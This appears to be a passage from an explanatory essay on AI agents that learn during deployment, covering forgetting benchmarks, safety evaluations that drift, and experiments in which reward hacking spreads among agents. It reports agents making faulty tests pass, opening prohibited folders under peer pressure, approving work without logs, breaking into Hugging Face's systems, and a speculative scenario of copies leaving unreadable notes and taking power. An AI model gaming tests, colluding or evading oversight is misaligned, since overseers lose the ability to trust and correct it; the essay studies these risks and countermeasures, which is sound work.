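- Lamarckian: members of the badly adapted line close 10% of the gap to the best behavior in each generation and pass on the improvement.
- Agent-directed: before this learning takes place, an agent generates variants of its behavior, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best.

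| Process | Generations until regret falls to 1% of its initial level |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the right behavior is rare at first, and the rarer it is, the longer the delay. The model leaves out mutation, so selection cannot produce the behavior if no member of the population starts with it. With learning, the population adapts even in that case.

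In this example, learning reduces regret faster than selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If it closed only 5%, selection would be faster once the well-adapted line had become common. But learning alone would still reduce regret to 1% in about 45 generations, while selection would take 145.

The ranking also depends on Lo and Zhao's assumption that learning and search always move behavior in the right direction. They therefore consider an evaluator whose target is slightly wrong. The agent then moves toward the wrong behavior while its measured performance keeps improving, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. The population recovers only because the well-adapted line eventually outgrows the line that followed the evaluator.

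That correction can be very slow. If the target were 0.58 instead of 0.60, the formula implies that regret would eventually halve about every 420 generations, compared with about every four in the Darwinian example. Competition takes so long to remove an error that small because it does little harm in any one generation.

### What present methods can learn

The example assumed that an AI learns useful lessons and keeps them, but current methods often fail at one or the other. A neural network stores many skills in the same weights, so training it on a new task can damage its performance on old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

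*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small model with published weights. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt without changing its weights, improved results on the financial questions by almost 40%. It lost nearly all of this gain during the biology stage, so keeping the weights fixed does not prevent forgetting. Only SDFT, which trains the model on new examples while keeping it close to its previous version, finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

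That caution became a weakness when the model had to replace outdated facts. In a test on facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, SDFT struggled to learn the new facts. It also damaged old knowledge, with its score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Among the methods that change weights, GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, learned the new facts best.

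GRPO did badly, however, in a test with noisy rewards, where the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. A sensible prediction can easily turn out wrong, and a method that treats each result as reliable may reinforce a bad habit that happened to produce a correct prediction. GRPO's accuracy fell for both past and future years, while SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. No method did well in every test. A law firm's AI would need to drop a repealed statute at once without abandoning a good strategy because of one unlucky verdict.

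Newer methods forget less. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) replaces GEPA's single evolving prompt with a repertoire. After the last of the same three tasks, the repertoire method's score for retaining the earlier tasks had fallen by 0.31 points, compared with 11.82 for GEPA and 8.32 for GRPO.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to a separate copy for each customer. It updates an adapter, a small set of additional weights, while the agent is in use, and keeps the main model's weights fixed. In the test, Qwen3-8B had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, changing its attacks as the agent improved. The agent went through 100 scenarios and stored its experiences so that it could train on each one several times.

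Without learning, the agent followed the rules in 27.2% of cases. With examples from earlier scenarios in its input, it scored 24.1%. With the best way of training the adapter, it scored 75.2% and forgot roughly half as much as it did with the examples, but performance collapsed when it trained on old experiences for too long. This is fast learning from little experience, but an automatic checker told the agent whether it had followed the rules, and few firms could supply such clear feedback on most of their work.

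Google researchers have tried to build learning into the model itself. In Titans, a design they published at the end of 2024, a memory module changes its own weights as the model reads, and changes them more when the input is surprising. The largest version had only 760 million weights. Their later design, Hope, updates some parts of the network often and others rarely, so that the slower parts can preserve older knowledge. In one test, a model with this kind of memory learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that learned only from examples in its input lost the first language when it started on the second, while the model whose memory updated at three speeds kept nearly all of its original performance. A developer has to train a model to use such a memory, so this way of learning would reach customers in a new model generation.

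Separate weights also take more hardware to serve. A chip can load one model's weights and use them to answer many customers' requests together, but it can't do this if every customer has a different model. Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Full copies for 10,000 customers would need 160 terabytes, while adapters 1% as large would need 1.6 terabytes, plus the shared model. Training requires additional hardware. Fallah and colleagues used two high-end chips for their one small agent, one to run it and one to train it.

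Most of the evidence suggests that deployed copies learn through stored text, though it is unclear whether any leading developer already updates a model's weights separately for each user. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from October, describes Claude Cowork and Codex as systems that retain experience through memories and skills. It tested 17 combinations of leading models and scaffolds, all with fixed weights, on 120 series of five work assignments in which later assignments build on earlier ones. An agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next.

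The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even though agents got feedback after a failure and could try once more. The second try raised the typical agent's score by only 5.3 points. The agents may have failed some assignments because the work was hard rather than because they had learned too little from earlier ones.

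Stored text can survive the replacement of a model, an advantage that may outweigh its limits. An adapter fits only the model it was trained with. Suppose a firm's copy learns enough in a year to raise its ceiling from 40% to 64%, and the developer then releases a model with a ceiling of 60% before any local learning. If the old lessons exist only in an adapter, the firm would lose four points at first by switching. If they are in notes that the new model can use, the firm could switch and keep much of what its AI had learned. Releases therefore still matter when copies learn on the job, and a developer that retires its models every year could repeatedly erase lessons that its customers had stored in weights.

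### Tests of a system that keeps changing

When a developer tests a model and then leaves its weights alone, the results describe the model that customers use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant that passes its tests and then keeps updating its weights in response to users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them than the tested version was. Many users who object to its refusals also have legitimate reasons, so as it learns to satisfy users, it refuses less often. After six months, the test results no longer describe the assistant in use, although nobody has attacked it or meant to change its behavior.

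The model could also forget its safety training, since learning changes the weights that make it refuse harmful requests. And it could learn habits its developer would never have chosen to train. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares such a model to people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. A law firm's AI that learned from the firm's billing could become less honest in the same way.

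Testing again during deployment would help, but it is harder than testing before a release. A developer can write an artificial memory for a test, but would struggle to imitate months of events that each led to the next. A system that learns during a test may learn how to pass it, so the developer would have to switch learning off for the test or discard what the system learned from it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers the risks of continual learning much smaller when updates are bounded, so that the system stays close to the version the developer tested, and legible, so that people can read them. Notes in plain language meet both conditions more easily than changes to weights. A developer can search the notes for dangerous information and delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a particular lesson from a model's weights. An adapter falls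 between the two because its contents are hard to read, but the developer can remove it entirely and return to the tested model.

Readable notes can still change behavior a great deal, as rewritten prompts did in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues. Agents can also copy text to each other more easily than weights, so a harmful lesson may spread further as text, even though text is easier to inspect.

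The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests measuring how far a deployed system has moved from the tested version and retesting it once the difference passes a limit. It also proposes logging what a system has learned and separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe. Researchers might eventually check directly whether the mechanisms behind a model's refusals are still intact. The Initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

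A limit on change would partly turn continual learning back into a series of releases. Suppose regulators required each copy to pass a new test whenever it had learned enough to add six points of delegation. A copy that added two points a month would need a test every three months, so an industry with 10,000 separate copies would need 40,000 tests a year. Automated testing might handle that many, but expert reviewers could not. A developer that runs the copies on its own computers could stop them from learning until they passed. A firm that runs a model with published weights could skip the test, and its AI would go on learning while its competitors waited for their results.

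## The 2026 swarm experiments: agents that pick up cheating from one another

Agents that can read each other's work can influence each other even without a system for sharing memories. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on how cheating spreads this way, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Five of the six models came from OpenAI and one, Claude Opus 5.5, came from Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied 16,129 of the agents, so the results mostly describe its behavior.

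### A test that honest code cannot pass

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or tailoring code to particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that input. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and AI readers then checked them without knowing which condition each agent had been in.

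Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that their code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but did not receive the sentence.

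Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In these live teams, however, the agents that saw a cheat may also have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore ran further experiments that controlled what agents saw:

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
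| One accepted cheat in the record (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat in the record (GPT-4.1) | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat in the record (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 17% | 58% |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

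Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The code also shows them how to pass the test, even when it is labeled "rejected". Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

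### Networks of 256 agents

To see how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors. In each network, one planted agent cheated every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 could do either. No code carried an "accepted" label.

When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

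The planted agent did not cause all of the cheating. Only six agents in each network could see its code in the first round, but about 21 of the 191 (11%) cheated. Another experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail also leads agents to cheat. After seeing six fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The spread also depended on the problem. The networks worked on two problems, and on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

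Even so, behavior changed across many agents while their weights stayed fixed and no developer released a new model. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, new behavior spread because copies of successful agents replaced bankrupt ones. In Vaid's networks, agents changed what they did after reading a neighbor's code, so none had to be replaced. A developer that had tested GPT-5.6 Luna only in isolation would have expected little cheating.

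### When cheating spreads and when it dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found similar copying, but their ranking of models was very different from that in Vaid's study, where the Anthropic model was the one that resisted. Hu and colleagues trained small models on programming tasks with an easily tricked grading system until the models learned to trick it. Other agents then received code from these models as examples for new tasks. With three examples from the source that led to more cheating, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69% of its submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 in 52%, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%.

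The lower figure for Opus 5 suggests that a newer model can be harder to influence. But when agents could try again, Opus 5 cheated in 48% of cases where its first attempt had failed, compared with 27% for Opus 4.7. A model's resistance evidently depends on the situation as well as its training.

Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in chains, with each agent learning from the code of the one before. Suppose a small share x of the code that passes the tests is cheating, and each new agent sees k examples. The chance that one of them is a cheat is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent copies a single cheat successfully, and u its rate of honest success. About kθx of its attempts pass by cheating and about u pass honestly, so the share of cheating in the next agent's passing code is roughly

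x′ = (kθ/u) x

Cheating grows from a low level if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying, and u is the share of tasks that agents solve honestly. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is 0.5/u. If agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly, the ratio is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If they solve only 25%, the ratio is 2, and cheating doubles at each step while it is still rare.

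The chains broadly followed this pattern. Across all tasks, honest solutions diluted the cheats. On tasks that were hard for the model, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had gone, and in one case it grew. In that case, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive.

The most dangerous tasks to delegate are those that models can only sometimes do. If competition pushes firms to delegate these tasks, it also makes cheating more likely to spread among agents. A better model would reduce the spread on the same tasks, but the problem would return when firms gave it harder ones.

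### Evidence beyond programming

Other experiments found that agents follow what their teammates do more than what they say. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test by the security company Check Point in which an agent needed a file from a prohibited folder to finish a financial report. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind about the rule, and in 98% when eight did. Arguments for breaking the rule reduced violations from 33% to between 9% and 17%. Check Point scripted all the teammates' messages and tested one model.

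In a study from Stanford and Georgia Tech, pairs of agents were supposed to approve each other's work only after seeing a complete log, but the log was too long to send. GPT-5.6 Luna often began approving work without the log after its partner had done so and earned a reward, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents work to continue in which another agent was partway through breaking a rule. Between 40% and 95% took the prohibited action, depending on the model, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. Wu and colleagues stress that they did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak.

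The closest case outside an experiment happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had turned a shared software cache into a message board. An investigation that Wu and colleagues cite counted about 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack. One agent wrote that the exploit was out of scope, but added "task impossible, peers doing it". However, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the messages may have encouraged an existing tendency.

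### What is missing for selection

Vaid's experiments clearly meet Lewontin's condition of variation, since some agents cheat and others don't, but they do not show lasting inheritance. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was more likely to cheat on a new problem, but only within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if it hadn't. With 168 agents in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

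Shared memory files could make such habits last. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had agents meet in pairs and erased their conversations between meetings, leaving only their files. Some ideas survived ten such steps. Agents passed on an instruction in 55% of later meetings if they had saved it in a file that loads automatically at the start of each session, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. Many ideas faded as agents reworded them, and the most durable ones included an instruction to copy the text exactly. The researchers had used an automated search to find messages that spread well, so the experiment shows that ideas can spread this way but doesn't measure how often they do so naturally.

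Memory can also hold bad habits without anyone designing them to spread. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents that kept records of past successes and failures sometimes behaved unsafely in a test where the same models without memory never did. They also learned shortcuts that had tended to earn good ratings. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that goals a deliberately misaligned agent had left in memory could influence later agents even after 100 unrelated sessions.

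Pooled updates to a model's weights could spread cheating further, but this is still conjecture. If a developer trained its next checkpoint on work that its tests or users had accepted, the training data would include undetected cheats, and every customer would receive the habit with the update. Vaid calls it an open problem whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting misalignment.

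The other missing part is a competitive advantage for agents that cheat. Hu and colleagues measured one inside a team, where an AI coordinator chose among four programming agents based on their past work and test results. Several of the models used as coordinator picked the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent. A cheater could therefore get more work, and more agents would see its code.

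Nobody has measured such a gain between firms. Agents that ran simulated vending machine businesses refused refunds and fixed prices to increase profits, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026). That shows a motive, but not that dishonest firms outgrow honest ones. Much would depend on whom the cheating fools. A law firm whose agents learn to get past its internal checks will file worse briefs and may lose clients. If the agents learn to pad bills without clients noticing, the firm may grow, and its competitors may copy its methods.

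### Which values would spread

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers what would happen if agents passed on goals as well as tricks. An agent might pick up a bad goal from a badly designed job, turn it into a consistent aim by reflecting on it, and save it in a memory that other agents read. The paper relies on Alex Mallen's argument in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to make later agents share its values, while an agent that cares only about its current task does not. Values that lead agents to seek long-term influence are therefore especially likely to spread, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous.

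In Mallen's example, an AI occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems and leaves notes about this in a memory that people cannot read. Later copies adopt the concern and strengthen it, until it motivates them to take power over the company. Mallen called this risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. Vaid's cheats, by contrast, spread because they helped the agents that copied them pass a test.

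A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread*, doubts that power-seeking values would spread through text. The commenter expects selection among written memories to be weaker and more benign than selection during training, so careless work and reward hacking should spread first. The commenter also expects memories that help immediately to outcompete those that serve a distant goal. Mallen replies that deployment gives an agent more reason to think ahead than training does, because its work continues and later copies can affect it.

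The experiments so far fit the commenter's view better. Cheating spread easily in several of them, but Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on none of the harmful ideologies. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on, and the same search found no messages that spread through posts on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

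### Memories that people can read and erase

If agents keep their lessons as readable text, people can delete a bad habit before it spreads further. Mallen also suggests giving agents separate memories, clearing them periodically, and using a monitor that does not read those memories, so that whatever influences the agents cannot influence the monitor. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, and warned agents sometimes persuaded others to remove the instruction from their files.

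Inspection can fail, however. When Das and colleagues had an AI check what agents wrote to memory, harmful goals still reached and influenced later agents in 34% of runs, down from 71%. Most agents also copied the cheat despite Vaid's audit note, so deleting a bad example may work better than marking it as bad, though Vaid did not test this. Deletion works only if people can find every copy, and clearing a whole memory also removes the useful lessons a firm wanted it for.

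A new model release could also stop cheating from being passed on, if the new model ignores bad examples that its predecessor would have followed. The security company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while several other developers' models had rates of 10% or more, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But low rates for agents working alone would not show that they ignore bad examples, since GPT-5.6 Luna also rarely cheated until it saw a teammate do it. A firm that moves its old memory files to a new model would need to test the two together.
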